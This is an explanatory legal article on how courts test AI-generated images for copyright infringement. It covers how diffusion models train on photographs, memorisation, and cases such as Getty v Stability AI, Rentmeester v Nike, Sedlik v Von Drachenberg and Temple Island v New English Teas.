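# Copyright in AI-generated images: how courts test for infringement when no training photograph is reproduced

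## How image generators learn from photographs, and what a copyright claim must prove

Image generators are programs that make new pictures from a written description, or prompt. Companies build them by training a neural network on very large collections of images from the internet, many of them photographs whose owners gave no permission. Copyright gives the author of an original work control over who may copy it, and photographers, picture agencies and film studios have sued, arguing that the generators infringe their copyright. The Congressional Research Service's *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Copyright Law* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, cites a survey that counts more than 150 American copyright suits against AI companies, though not all of them concern pictures. Many are undecided, and the allegations in those cases remain unproven.

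The image cases are difficult because most generated pictures (usually called outputs) don't closely match any single photograph. A website that posts a stolen photograph has plainly copied it, but a generator trained on that photograph and a couple of billion others may produce an output that shares its subject, mood and perhaps camera angle. Whether that output infringes depends partly on how the generator used the photograph in training.

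### From photograph to weights

Stable Diffusion, the generator at issue in several of the leading cases, is a diffusion model. This type of neural network learns from training images how to make an image by removing noise step by step. The network performs a long series of calculations using numbers called weights, which determine what it produces. In *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), the English High Court's judgment on Stable Diffusion, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith explained that the weights start as random values and that training adjusts them repeatedly.

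Suppose a photographer posts a captioned picture of a lighthouse at dusk. If the picture ends up in the training set, this is roughly what happens to it.

1. Software downloads the photograph. Stable Diffusion's developers worked from LAION-5B, a public list of 5.85 billion image links with captions. The list holds no pictures, so anyone who trains on it has to fetch, and thereby copy, each one.
2. The software crops and shrinks the photograph to a standard size, 512 by 512 pixels in the early public versions.
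3. A separate network, called an autoencoder, compresses those pixels into a much smaller grid. In Stable Diffusion some 786,000 colour values become about 16,000 numbers, which makes everything afterwards cheaper to compute.
4. The software mixes random noise into the grid. Write z for the compressed photograph and ε for the noise; the mixture is x = a·z + b·ε, where a² + b² = 1. The software picks the proportions at random. With a close to 1 the lighthouse is hardly disturbed, and with a close to 0 there is little left but static.
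5. The network receives x, the caption and the noise level, and predicts ε. Its error is the average squared difference between that prediction and the noise actually added.
6. The software shifts every weight by a tiny amount, in whichever direction would have made the error smaller.

Training makes an enormous number of these adjustments, on batches of pictures, with fresh noise each time the lighthouse photograph is used again. No step in the procedure directs the network to store the photograph. But the network can separate noise from picture only if its weights reflect what pictures tend to look like, including that lighthouses are tall and pale, that the sky at dusk shades from orange to blue, and that the captions "lighthouse" and "dusk" go with those features.

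To generate a picture, the software runs the process in reverse. It starts with a grid of pure noise. The network, guided by the user's prompt, predicts the noise in the grid, and the software subtracts some of the predicted noise. After a few dozen rounds, the autoencoder turns the cleaned grid into pixels. The judge in *Getty* noted that this stage needs no training photographs and that the model does not store its training data, though that data indirectly controls much of what the model does.

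### Two bytes per picture

The size of Stable Diffusion's model file gives some support to the view that the model does not store its training photographs. The training set came to two billion pairs of images and captions, according to the developer's comments in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, a report on AI training released in pre-publication form in May 2025. The early public versions had roughly a billion weights, which fill a file of about four gigabytes. That leaves two bytes, or sixteen bits, per picture, when giving each picture a unique serial number would take thirty-one bits. A small compressed photograph takes perhaps 50 kilobytes, so a complete archive would be some 25,000 times larger than the model file, which therefore cannot store every image.

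An average, however, does not show how much of a model's capacity each photograph takes up. A thousand photographs at 50 kilobytes each come to 50 megabytes, a little over one per cent of the file. A model could therefore retain a great deal of a few photographs and nothing recognisable of most, although it does not store them as separate image files and whatever it retains is probably spread across many weights. It is most likely to retain pictures that appear many times in the training set, because each appearance pushes the weights in the same direction. Researchers call this retention memorisation, and they have recovered near copies of some training images from Stable Diffusion.

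AI companies and copyright owners gave the Copyright Office conflicting accounts of whether models contain copies of their training data. Google wrote that no copy is present in the model, and OpenAI called the weights "large strings of numbers" reflecting statistical relationships. Publishers responded with examples of models producing near-identical copies of works they had trained on. The Office drew on two scholars, A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann, who reconcile these positions by pointing out that the patterns a model learns range from highly abstract to highly specific, and that at the specific end the pattern is the memorised work itself. This seems right, because step 6 makes whatever changes to the weights reduce the error, whether they capture lighthouses in general or one particular lighthouse. It also means that "the model contains no copies" is too broad as a general claim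 about models. In *Getty*, however, the claimants did not contend that Stable Diffusion stored copies of their pictures.

### Training, model and output

A photographer can claim infringement by the copies made for training, by the model itself, or by the images it generates. These claims require different evidence and face different defences, and much of the confusion about AI and copyright comes from treating them as one claim.

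Training involves making copies. Steps 1 to 3 above produce a downloaded file, a resized version and a compressed one. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Sneak Peak* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Copyright Office's training report, records that most commenters agreed or did not dispute that acquiring and curating the data involves the right of reproduction. The Office added that developers reproduce works temporarily when they show them to the model in batches. A claim over these copies does not depend on what the model later generates. If the lighthouse photograph was in the training set, the company copied it, even if no output ever contains a lighthouse, and the dispute is then about whether the copying was lawful.

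In a claim against the model, the copyright owner argues that the file of weights is itself a copy, or at least an infringing object, so anyone who distributes the file also infringes. This claim depends heavily on memorisation. Jenner & Block's *US Copyright Office Releases “Pre-Publication Version” of Report on Copyright Issues* summarises the Copyright Office's view that weights can contain copies of the works a model has memorised, much as other digital files encode or compress content. The Office's view does not bind a court.

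A claim about an output involves the usual side-by-side comparison of two pictures, and the law of similarity applies mainly here. The U.S. Copyright Office postponed this subject to a planned fourth part of its study, but its project page, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, lists only the first three parts.

In *Getty*, the picture agency Getty Images started with all three claims, but only the claim about the model reached judgment. Getty abandoned the training claim because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. It dropped the output claim after Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, blocked the prompts that had produced the disputed images. Neither claim was dropped because a judge had compared the images and found them too different.

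### The elements of an American claim

In the United States a claimant must prove ownership of a valid copyright and the copying of original elements of the work. Proving ownership is often simple for a photographer who kept the rights to the picture, but it can be laborious for an agency. Getty bought some of its pictures outright, acquired others through employees and holds others under licences from outside photographers, and only the owner of an exclusive right can sue on it. The work must also be registered with the Copyright Office before a lawsuit, although copyright exists without registration.

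To prove copying, a claimant must meet two separate requirements. The first is copying in fact, meaning that the defendant actually drew on the claimant's work. The second is substantial similarity, meaning that the defendant's work shares enough of the protected expression in the claimant's work, which consists of the claimant's original creative choices. A claim fails if the defendant copied in fact but took nothing protected, or made something very similar without copying.

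Claimants rarely have direct proof of copying in fact, because copying seldom has witnesses. They usually rely on similarities that suggest copying, together with evidence of access, meaning that the defendant had an opportunity to see or use the work. The Congressional Research Service notes that evidence that an AI program was trained on the work might show access. Access could therefore be easy to prove when a model's training list is public, but very hard when the company keeps the list secret.

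Access can also come through a person who had the image. Alcon Entertainment, a producer of the film *Blade Runner 2049*, alleges that Tesla used an AI image generator to turn an image from the film into a picture for a company event. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Alcon Entertainment, LLC v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), the judge let the claim of literal copying go forward, citing "general similarities" between the two images and Tesla's earlier receipt of a high-resolution copy of the original. The judge also rejected the argument by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, that any use of the film image was only an intermediate step towards a new and different picture. The ruling came on a motion to dismiss, where a judge asks only whether the allegations are plausible. It still suggests that a claimant may not need the training data if someone had a copy of the image and could put it into a generator.

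If a plaintiff cannot prove access, a court may still infer copying from "striking similarity," meaning that the two works are so alike that coincidence or a common source cannot reasonably explain the likeness. This standard is hard to meet for photographs, because two people who independently photograph the same lighthouse from the same spot at sunset will take nearly the same picture. An output that repeated the exact positions of the gulls in one photograph, or a scratch on the original print, would be stronger evidence of copying.

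Strong proof that a defendant had access to a work does not reduce the similarity a claimant must show. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, used to accept less similarity when the evidence of access was strong, but it abandoned that rule in 2020 in *Skidmore v. Led Zeppelin*. This matters for image generators because a model trained on two billion pictures has had access to a large share of what photographers have put online.

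Courts test for substantial similarity in several ways, such as asking whether an ordinary observer would find that two works share a "total concept and feel". Under any of these tests, the similarity has to lie in protected expression. Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Yonay v. Paramount Pictures Corporation* summarises a Ninth Circuit case in which the heirs of the journalist who wrote the article behind *Top Gun* sued over the film's sequel. They lost, and the trial judge excluded their expert's opinion because the expert had not filtered out the unprotected elements before comparing the works. The requirement is the same when a plaintiff alleges that the defendant used AI. According to Law360's *Hachette Gets AI Book Cover IP Claims Tossed, For Now*, a New York federal judge dismissed a freelance artist's claims that the publisher Hachette had used AI to derive book covers from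 his artwork, because he had not shown substantial similarity.

The United Kingdom's counterpart to substantial similarity is the rule that a defendant must have taken all or a "substantial part" of a work. English judges decide whether a part is substantial by its quality more than its quantity, and look for the author's own intellectual creation in what the defendant took.

In the United States, a claimant who proves every element can still lose if the court finds fair use, a defence that permits some unlicensed copying. Courts decide whether copying is fair use by weighing four factors set out in the Copyright Act. The defence matters most for the copies made in training, on which American judges have reached different results.

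### Independent creation

Copyright forbids only copying, which makes it weaker than a patent. Someone who creates the same picture without using the claimant's has not infringed, however close the match. Judge Learned Hand wrote in 1936 that a person who composed Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn" without ever having known it would be an author too. Lawyers call independent creation a defence, but strictly it is a denial of copying, which the claimant must still prove.

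The evidence often consists of dates. Loeb & Loeb's *Ryder v. Cameron* (2026) recounts an earlier dispute in which the writer Eric Ryder said that the film *Avatar* drew on his story *KRZ*. A California court found it undisputed that the director, James Cameron, had finished and circulated a predecessor script before *KRZ* existed. The case was in state court, so it was not a copyright claim, but the same chronology would defeat one because nobody can copy a story before it is written.

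Under this rule, a generator has not copied the lighthouse photograph if the photograph was absent from the training data and no user supplied it in a prompt. The case is harder when the model did train on the photograph and its developer says the lighthouse in the output derives from the many thousands of others in the training set. That might well be true, but it might be impossible to establish from the output alone. Human defendants have had little success with the comparable argument that they had forgotten the original. In 1976 a federal court in New York held George Harrison liable for copying the song "He's So Fine" in "My Sweet Lord", while accepting that he had done so subconsciously. It is unsettled how far that reasoning applies to a network whose weights one photograph has shifted very slightly.

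The defence concerns what actually happened, so showing that the defendant could have made something similar does not help. Reed Smith's *This is not the defense you're looking for* describes *Vedros v. Sterling Group*, a Pennsylvania case of May 2026. For a dog-food campaign, Nick Vedros had photographed a dog with its front paws on a scale while a cat looked on. A puppy seller put the entire photograph at the top of a blog post about canine obesity. As part of its fair use defence, the seller argued that the original had no real market to harm because AI could have generated a similar picture. Chief Judge Matthew Brann answered that, by this logic, copyright would protect only works that no machine or human could recreate.

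### Ideas and style

Judge Brann also remarked in *Vedros* that the puppy seller could have photographed its own dogs on a scale. Vedros owned his particular photograph of an overweight dog being weighed, but anyone was free to use the idea. Section 102(b) of the Copyright Act, 17 U.S.C. 102(b), codifies this principle by denying protection to "any idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle, or discovery", however original the work that contains it.

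In *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony* (1884), the Supreme Court held that a photograph can qualify for copyright when the photographer makes creative decisions about elements such as composition, arrangement and lighting. Those decisions, as they appear in the picture, are its protected expression. An original combination of them can be protected even if each one is commonplace on its own.

Style is harder to classify as idea or expression, because a photographer's style consists of the same sort of decisions, repeated from one picture to the next. The copyright statute doesn't mention style, and courts generally treat it as an idea. According to the Congressional Research Service, copyright protects against the copying of specific works but doesn't protect an artist's general aesthetic. Someone who prompts a generator for a lighthouse "in the style of" a named photographer therefore doesn't infringe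 merely by asking, or by getting a picture with similar grain and a similar dark mood. The output may infringe if it reproduces the expression of a particular photograph. Many photographers find this unsatisfactory, since they may lose work to imitations of their look. But the rule long predates AI, and without it the first person to photograph lighthouses in fog with a long exposure could have stopped everyone else from doing so.

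### Who owns the output

Whether anyone owns a generated image is a separate question from whether it infringes. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture that, by his account, his AI system had made on its own. In March 2025 a federal appeals court held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that copyright requires a human author, and on 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined without comment to review the case (Bomboy 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*).

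The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (January 2025) concluded that with current technology, prompts alone give users too little control to make them authors, although they can claim copyright in their own edits and arrangements. Jason Allen is testing this in *Allen v. Perlmutter*, over an image he generated with Midjourney and then altered. According to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *Copyrighting AI and Art*, Allen argues that photographers receive copyright even when chance shapes the result. The government replied in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) that he could probably have registered his own alterations if he had disclaimed the generated material. Both sides have asked for judgment without a trial, and the Congressional Research Service reported no ruling as of 17 November 2026.

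A human author can also lose rights by infringing. Under 17 U.S.C. 103(a), copyright does not extend to any part of a new work that unlawfully uses someone else's copyrighted material, so a designer who spends a week retouching an infringing output may own very little of it.

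## How courts compare two photographs: Rentmeester, Sedlik and Temple Island

Long before image generators existed, advertisers hired photographers to re-create famous pictures and artists copied portraits by hand, producing works that resembled the originals without duplicating them. A generated image that looks like a photographer's work raises much the same problem, so judges will probably start from these older cases. The cases reached different results. In *Rentmeester*, an American photographer lost even though the defendant's picture was plainly based on his, while the English claimant in *Temple Island* won on comparable facts. In *Sedlik*, the Ninth Circuit is now reconsidering a test it has used for half a century.

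### Two photographs of Michael Jordan

The leading American case is *Rentmeester v. Nike*, over a photograph of Michael Jordan that appeared in *Life* magazine. Judge Watford's opinion (2018) took the photographer's allegations as true. Jacobus Rentmeester photographed Jordan in 1984, when Jordan was a student at the University of North Carolina. He chose a grassy knoll rather than a basketball court and planted a hoop there on a tall pole. He had Jordan leap towards it with his legs split, in a pose inspired by the *grand jeté* in ballet, holding the ball above his head in his left hand. Rentmeester shot from below, so that the viewer looks up at Jordan against the sky.

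Nike paid $150 to borrow two transparencies of Rentmeester's photograph, for slide presentations only. In late 1984 or early 1985 it hired another photographer, who also shot Jordan outdoors and from below, leaping towards a lone hoop with the ball in his left hand. This time the background was the Chicago skyline, because Jordan had joined the Chicago Bulls. When Rentmeester threatened to sue, Nike paid him $15,000 to keep using its own photograph on posters and billboards for two years. He alleges that Nike kept using it well after the two years ended. In 1987 Nike turned Jordan's outline in its photograph into the Jumpman logo, and in 2015 Rentmeester sued over both the photograph and the logo.

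The trial judge dismissed the case before either side had gathered evidence, and the Ninth Circuit agreed. Watford accepted most of what Rentmeester argued. He called the photograph highly original and presumed that Nike had copied from it, since Nike had held the transparencies and the two pictures obviously shared a concept. The only remaining issue was whether Nike had taken enough of the protected expression to infringe, which American courts call unlawful appropriation.

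A judge first filters out what copyright doesn't protect, including ideas, material in the public domain, and *scènes à faire*, the stock features that usually come with a subject. Much of a novel remains after this, including its dialogue, characters and sequence of events. Protected and unprotected elements are harder to separate in photographs. A photograph reflects choices of subject, pose, lighting, camera angle and depth of field, but Watford held that copyright protects none of these in isolation. A photographer who discovers a new lighting technique can't stop others from using it. Others could even use Jordan's pose, although Rentmeester had invented it. Watford pointed out that a photograph of Jordan in exactly that pose, taken from directly overhead, would look very little like Rentmeester's.

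Copyright protects the way a photographer combines these elements, which lawyers call selection and arrangement. Watford took this rule from the law on factual compilations. Someone who compiles a directory can own an original choice and ordering of facts, but not the facts themselves.

Nike argued that photographs should therefore receive only "thin" protection, as compilations do, so that only a near-identical copy would infringe. The court rejected that as a general rule and held that the strength of protection depends on how much creative freedom the photographer had. A photographer taking a product shot of a vodka bottle has few choices, and in an earlier case the Ninth Circuit had held that subtle differences in lighting, angle and background were enough to avoid infringement. Rentmeester had chosen nearly everything in his picture, so it received the broadest protection available to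 a photograph.

He lost anyway, because of differences such as these:

| Element | Rentmeester's photograph | Nike's photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan's limbs | Bent, suggesting forward movement | Straight, suggesting upward movement |
| Jordan's place in the frame | Fairly small, left of centre | Large, exactly centred |
| Foreground | Grassy knoll | None |
| Background | Cloudless blue sky, sun at lower right | Chicago skyline, orange and purple sky, no sun |
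| Light on Jordan | Partly in shadow | Bright all over |
| Hoop | On a tall pole, apparently out of reach | Along the right-hand edge, within reach |

Watford concluded that the pictures shared only general ideas: Jordan dunking in a balletic leap, an outdoor setting without the usual court, and a low angle that put him against the sky. Rentmeester could not own those ideas, "even in combination". A photographer can describe almost any picture as a combination of features, but the claim succeeds only if the defendant took the combination as the photograph expresses it. This limit matters for generated images because a typical prompt is also a list of features, usually at about the level of generality that Watford treated as free for anyone to use.

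The opinion is less severe when one highly original element is copied closely, which can count for more than copying several loosely. Watford wrote that a jury might well have found infringement if Nike's photographer had replicated the details of the pose, even though the background and lighting were different.

Judge John Owens dissented in part. He agreed with the majority on the legal rules and the result for the logo, but thought the court should not have decided the claim over the Nike photograph without evidence or a jury. He thought a reasonable juror might give more weight to the shared pose, angle, silhouette and isolated hoop than to the differences. In their *Reply Brief* (2019), Rentmeester's lawyers asked the Supreme Court to take the case, arguing that the Ninth Circuit had in effect required the two photographs to be almost identical. The Supreme Court declined.

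That is an advocate's description, and Watford's remark about the pose contradicts it. But the criticism has some merit, because almost any second photo session will produce differences in limbs, sky and framing. If those differences are enough to end a case at the outset, "broad" protection gives a photographer little defense against a careful re-creation.

### The extrinsic, intrinsic and ordinary observer tests

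The comparison in *Rentmeester* used only one of the two tests that courts in the Ninth Circuit usually apply. A claimant has to satisfy both.

Rentmeester lost on the extrinsic test, which is the filtering and comparison that Watford carried out. The test is meant to be objective. Experts can testify about it, and a judge can decide it without a jury if the answer is clear enough.

The intrinsic test is left to jurors, who compare the two works as ordinary reasonable observers, without expert help, and decide whether they are similar in "total concept and feel". The phrase goes back to a 1970 dispute over greeting cards. According to Bloomberg Government's *Tattoo Copyright Case Sparks Calls to Replace ‘Similarity’ Test*, the Ninth Circuit accepted in that case that most elements of the cards, such as common phrases, were unprotected on their own, but found the cards substantially similar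 as a whole.

The Second Circuit, which covers New York, makes a single comparison. Its standard test comes from a 1960 case about dress fabrics, in which Judge Learned Hand found infringement because an ordinary observer who had not "set out to detect the disparities" would tend to overlook them. When a work contains a lot of unprotected material, New York courts imagine a "more discerning" observer who ignores that material. A judge can make the whole comparison, including the overall impression, and dismiss a claim when no reasonable jury could find the works similar.

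The two circuits differ less in practice than in vocabulary. Watford complained in *Rentmeester* that the Ninth Circuit had no well-defined standard for when similarity in selection and arrangement becomes substantial, so he borrowed Hand's formula. The main difference is that a Ninth Circuit judge can reject a claim on the extrinsic test but must leave overall feel to the jury.

A New York case from 2005, *Mannion v. Coors*, shows how much the outcome may depend on the judge. Jonathan Mannion had photographed the basketball player Kevin Garnett from below, in a white T-shirt and heavy jewellery against a cloudy sky. A Coors beer billboard showed a different man with similar clothes, jewellery and sky, from a similar angle. The judge held that a reasonable jury could find for either side and declined to decide the question himself. He might have let a jury decide Rentmeester's claim too,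 and Watford might have dismissed Mannion's.

### Why access no longer lowers the bar

Rentmeester also argued that he should need to show less similarity because his evidence about the transparencies left no doubt that Nike had possessed his picture. The Ninth Circuit's inverse ratio rule gave him some support. Watford answered that the rule helped only to prove copying in fact, which was not the issue on appeal.

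Two years later the court abolished the inverse ratio rule in *Skidmore v. Led Zeppelin* (2020). The trustee of the songwriter Randy Wolfe claimed that Led Zeppelin had taken the opening of "Stairway to Heaven" from Wolfe's instrumental "Taurus". At trial the guitarist Jimmy Page admitted owning the album that contained "Taurus". The jury found that the band had had access to "Taurus", but that the two compositions were not similar under the extrinsic test. On appeal the trustee argued that the judge should have told the jurors about the rule.

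An enlarged panel of the Ninth Circuit gave several reasons for dropping the inverse ratio rule. The Copyright Act contains no such rule. If more access always reduces the similarity a claimant has to show, complete access should reduce it to nothing, and someone could then infringe a work merely by having seen it. Earlier judges had also never settled whether the rule applied to copying in fact or to unlawful appropriation, partly because they used "substantial similarity" for both. Finally, the court thought the rule unfair because it would give the strongest protection to the most popular works, which are the easiest to see.

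The judges were particularly concerned that a claimant can establish access by a trivial showing when almost anything is available on demand online, through streaming services such as Netflix. A huge training set raises the same concern.

Access can still help to prove copying in fact, and so can similarities in unprotected elements. For example, an odd prop that appears in both pictures may help to prove that one was copied from the other, even if copyright does not protect the idea of using the prop.

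### The Miles Davis tattoo

Rentmeester lost on the extrinsic test. Jeffrey Sedlik sued over a much closer copy, and his case reached a jury, but he lost on the intrinsic test.

Sedlik took a well-known portrait of the jazz trumpeter Miles Davis in 1989. Katherine Von Drachenberg, the tattoo artist known as Kat Von D, later used it without a licence as a reference for a free photorealistic tattoo on a friend's arm. CLL's *The Ninth Circuit Affirms Non-Infringement Verdict*, a law firm's summary, reports that she admitted basing the tattoo on the photograph, so there was little doubt about copying in fact.

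The case went to trial in January 2024. Naraghi's *When Substantial Similarity Becomes Subjective* explains that the jury found the tattoo was not substantially similar to the photograph. Some of the images that Von Drachenberg had posted on social media to show her at work were similar, since they reproduced the photograph itself, but the jury accepted her fair use defence, so Sedlik recovered nothing.

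He appealed, and on 2 January 2026 three Ninth Circuit judges upheld the verdict in *Sedlik v. Von Drachenberg*. Two of them criticized the intrinsic test they were applying. Judge Kim Wardlaw wrote that the test had fundamental flaws and that the court should consider abandoning it. Judge Anthony Johnstone, whose opinion Wardlaw joined, wrote that the court had created the test to protect the full expression in a work. Over the years, he wrote, the test lost its legal content and became "standardless", leaving jurors to reach a verdict with little guidance from copyright law.

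One of their objections is that jurors must compare the "total concept and feel" of two works, although the Copyright Act says that copyright never protects a concept. Wardlaw made this point, according to TAGAlliances, an alliance of professional firms. She also thought the test departed from *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991), the telephone directory case in which the Supreme Court concentrated on the original elements of a work. Watford took much of his reasoning from *Feist*. A juror deciding by overall feel may give a photographer credit for the subject, which nobody owns, or may overlook carefully copied lighting because one picture is a photograph and the other is a tattoo.

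The other main objection is that the arrangement favours defendants. According to Morgan Lewis' *Judges Criticize Ninth Circuit's Copyright Infringement Test in Concurring Opinions* (2026), a defendant who loses at trial can often ask an appeals court to re-examine the extrinsic test, while a claimant whose jury finds no intrinsic similarity has practically no recourse. Appellate judges can check whether a trial court filtered and compared the right elements, but they have no good way to review a jury's impression of how the works feel. Wardlaw proposed keeping the filtering of protected from unprotected elements as the whole test. The law firm Paul Weiss (2026) reports that she believed this would have changed the verdict.

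Two arguments support the intrinsic test's holistic comparison, though neither shows that the comparison should be almost immune from review. First, Watford acknowledged that photographs don't divide neatly into protected and unprotected parts, so someone has to compare the images as a whole. Second, ordinary viewers are the people who might buy or admire an imitation in place of the original.

On 9 June 2026, the Ninth Circuit agreed to have a larger panel rehear the appeal and vacated the January ruling, which therefore no longer counts as precedent (Law360, *9th Circ. Grants Rare Rehearing In Kat Von D Tattoo Fight*). At the hearing in late September, Sedlik's lawyer urged the judges to stop using the intrinsic test (Law360, *En Banc 9th Circ. Mulls Copyright Test Change In Tattoo Case*). No decision had appeared by early December 2026. HHR Art Law suggests that dropping the test could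 bring the Ninth Circuit closer to other federal appeals courts.

Both tests remain in force until the larger panel rules. Another panel decided the *Top Gun* case, *Yonay v. Paramount*, on the same day as the vacated *Sedlik* ruling. IP Update's *Top Gun and all that jazz* (2026) describes the case as showing the limits of selection-and-arrangement arguments.

A victory for Sedlik would most help photographers whose pictures a defendant has followed line by line, because a jury could no longer disregard that on the basis of a general impression. It would not have helped Rentmeester, whose case never reached the intrinsic test. Most generated images that merely resemble a photograph are closer to the Nike picture than to the tattoo.

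### A red bus on Westminster Bridge

In 2012 an English judge gave considerably more protection to a photograph that had been re-created. Justin Fielder, who ran a souvenir company, had photographed a red Routemaster bus crossing Westminster Bridge in front of the Houses of Parliament. He used Photoshop to turn everything except the bus grey, replace the sky with blank white, delete some people from the foreground and straighten the buildings. The work took him about 80 hours, including the photography trips. The picture sold well on mugs and key fobs.

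Nicholas Houghton's tea company put a similar image on its tins. After a first dispute ended in a settlement, he set out to make a version that would not infringe. He took three photographs of Parliament and the buildings around it and one of a bus parked on the Strand. A design firm combined them, using a stock photograph for parts of the bus. The result contained no part of Fielder's photograph.

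In *Temple Island v New English Teas*, Judge Birss (2012) held that the new image still infringed. He followed a method that the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, had set out in a case about fabric designs. Under this method, a judge first asks whether the defendant copied and, if so, which features, and then whether those features amount to a substantial part of the *claimant's* work. The judge does not then ask whether the two works look alike overall, because someone can take a substantial part of a picture and put it into one that looks quite different.

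The two pictures differed considerably. Houghton's image left out the river, the prominent arches of the bridge, the steps and the lamppost. Its bus was larger and stood to the right of centre instead of the left, and the façade of Parliament receded more sharply. But it kept the bright red bus against grey buildings and a blank white sky. The bus still travelled from right to left, with Big Ben on its right, the riverside façade behind it, no other obvious traffic and only a few small figures. Birss said he had not found the question easy. He decided for Fielder because Houghton's image kept the combination of colour contrasts and basic composition that made Fielder's visually interesting.

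Houghton had collected other pictures of London buses and Big Ben to try to show that the combination was commonplace, but they weakened his case. The other photographers had handled the same idea in noticeably different ways, such as putting the bus directly beneath the tower or a crowd in the foreground, which made the likeness between Fielder's image and Houghton's more significant. Birss also inferred that Houghton had looked for these pictures after deciding to make something like Fielder's, so they could not be the real source of his design.

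The developer of an image generator might do better with the same argument. Houghton found the other pictures too late for them to have influenced his idea, but a model trained on thousands of pictures of buses and Parliament may have drawn on them. Which pictures contributed to a particular output would be a difficult question of fact.

Birss suggested that Houghton could have avoided the problem by sending an independent photographer to Westminster with instructions to include a London bus, Big Ben and Parliament. The resulting photograph would have been lawful, even if it had been as attractive as Fielder's, because it would have been the product of the photographer's own skill. A user who types those instructions into a generator is doing something similar, provided the generator does not return Fielder's composition.

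Lee (2012), in *Did generic London image breach copyright*, called the decision controversial within weeks. Higher courts need not follow it, because it came from a court of first instance. A photographer should also be careful about relying on it for an ordinary snapshot, because Birss stressed that Fielder's image resulted from deliberate choices and manipulation. He left open how much protection a photographer gets for happening to press the button in the right place at the right time. He also rejected the broadest claim by Fielder's company, saying that many pictures could fit its verbal description of the image without infringing.

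Birss and Watford reached different results, but both started from the photographer's choices, refused to protect the idea behind the picture, and considered its elements in combination. They differed mainly in how they treated the defendant's changes. Watford took the changes to show that Nike's photographer had made a new selection and arrangement. To Birss they mattered only as far as they affected how much of Fielder's picture remained, and he found that enough remained for infringement. An English court using Birss's method might have asked whether the balletic leap, the low angle and the lone outdoor hoop together formed a substantial part of Rentmeester's photograph. I would not be surprised by a different result, though the altered limbs would still have been a serious obstacle to the claim.

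### The European test of recognisable elements

The Court of Justice of the European Union set out its approach on 4 December 2025, in two joined cases about furniture. A Swedish maker of dining tables had sued the retailer Mio, and the Swiss maker of the USM Haller shelving system had sued the online retailer konektra. Courts in Sweden and Germany had asked the Court how to decide whether such objects qualify for copyright and, if they do, what infringes it.

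The CJEU summarised its answer in a press release, *Copyright protection for utilitarian objects is subject to the same requirements* (2025). A judge must determine whether the defendant's object reproduces creative elements of the protected work "in a recognisable manner". Creative elements are those that reflect the author's free choices and personality, which excludes anything dictated by technical constraints. An original arrangement of familiar shapes can qualify, much as American law can protect an original arrangement of unprotected elements in a photograph.

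The test differs from American law in two ways. The Court held that whether two works create the same overall visual impression is irrelevant, whereas a Ninth Circuit jury has to decide something close to that question under the intrinsic test. Wolters Kluwer's *Author’s own personality reflected in works of applied art?* explains that the Court regards overall impression as a matter for design law, which separately protects the appearance of products. The degree of originality is also irrelevant. In the Ninth Circuit, a plain product shot gets thinner protection than Rentmeester's photograph, but a European judge who has found creative elements in both should protect them equally, although the plain shot will usually have fewer creative elements.

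Copying even a relatively small part of a work can infringe copyright if that part expresses the author's own creativity. Sharing a trend or source of inspiration is not infringement by itself. XLNC's *CJEU judgment in Mio & Konektra about copyright protection* adds that independent creation remains a full defence for someone who can prove it convincingly.

The Court did not explain who has to recognise the copied elements, and Wolters Kluwer's commentator criticises this omission. The commentator also objects that the Court took the recognisability test from a case about sampling sound recordings, where the law protects a producer's investment more than an author's creativity. Rosati (2025), in *CJEU broadly follows AG and recognizability approach in Mio/konektra judgment*, argues that an interior designer, a lay person and an AI model trained on hundreds of thousands of furniture designs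 would recognise different things, and she expects "endless chaos" for litigants and courts. That may be too pessimistic, since national judges are used to inventing a suitable observer when the law doesn't specify one. Until they do so here, lawyers can't predict the result in a close case with much confidence.

The judgment concerned tables and shelves, so applying it to photographs is an inference, though a strong one. The Court said that furniture must meet the same standard of originality as any other work, and it had already held in *Painer* (2011) that a portrait photograph can be its author's own intellectual creation. National courts have started to apply the new test. Mondaq's *The Fender Stratocaster Before the Regional Court of Düsseldorf* discusses its first application in Germany to a work of applied art, in a dispute over the electric guitar. British courts do not have to adopt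 the test because the judgment came after Brexit. Mishcon de Reya's *Have the copyright tables turned* (2026) treats the judgment as a reminder that the British and European approaches are diverging.

### A photograph and a generated image

Suppose the photographer of the lighthouse at dusk lay on the wet rocks so that the tower rose steeply above her, and waited until the setting sun turned the tower's left edge orange. She had also carried a white kitchen chair to the shore and stood it in a shallow pool on the left, facing the sea.

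Suppose a generator produces a picture of the same lighthouse, from the same low angle and in the same light, with an empty chair on the rocks. Unlike in the photograph, the chair is dark wood and stands on the right, there is no pool, and the tower fills more of the frame. The two files share no pixels. Suppose also that the photograph was in the training set and that a court accepts that the output derives from it. The chair would help to prove derivation, because few photographs of lighthouses include one.

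In the Ninth Circuit, a judge would filter out the lighthouse, the dusk, the low angle and the orange light as separate elements, along with the idea of an empty chair facing the sea. The photographer's copyright would still cover her particular arrangement of these elements, and that protection would be broad because she made so many free choices. But the generated image has a different chair in a different place, no pool, and different framing. Rentmeester lost because of differences like these, so the photographer would probably lose on the extrinsic test before a jury could consider the overall feel.

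A New York judge might be slower to dismiss the claim. An ordinary observer could remember both pictures as "the one with the chair and the lighthouse" and overlook the rest. A more discerning observer would discount the lighthouse and compare the chair, the angle and the light, and a reasonable juror might find those similar enough.

Her prospects are better under the approach in *Temple Island*. The judge would list what the output took from the photograph, which is the chair on the rocks beneath a steeply rising tower with one glowing edge, and would ask whether that combination is a substantial part of her picture. The combination is arguably what makes the picture interesting. Moving the chair from left to right would not necessarily avoid infringement, just as moving the bus did not for Houghton. Her difficulty would be proving that the features came from her photograph, which this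 example assumes.

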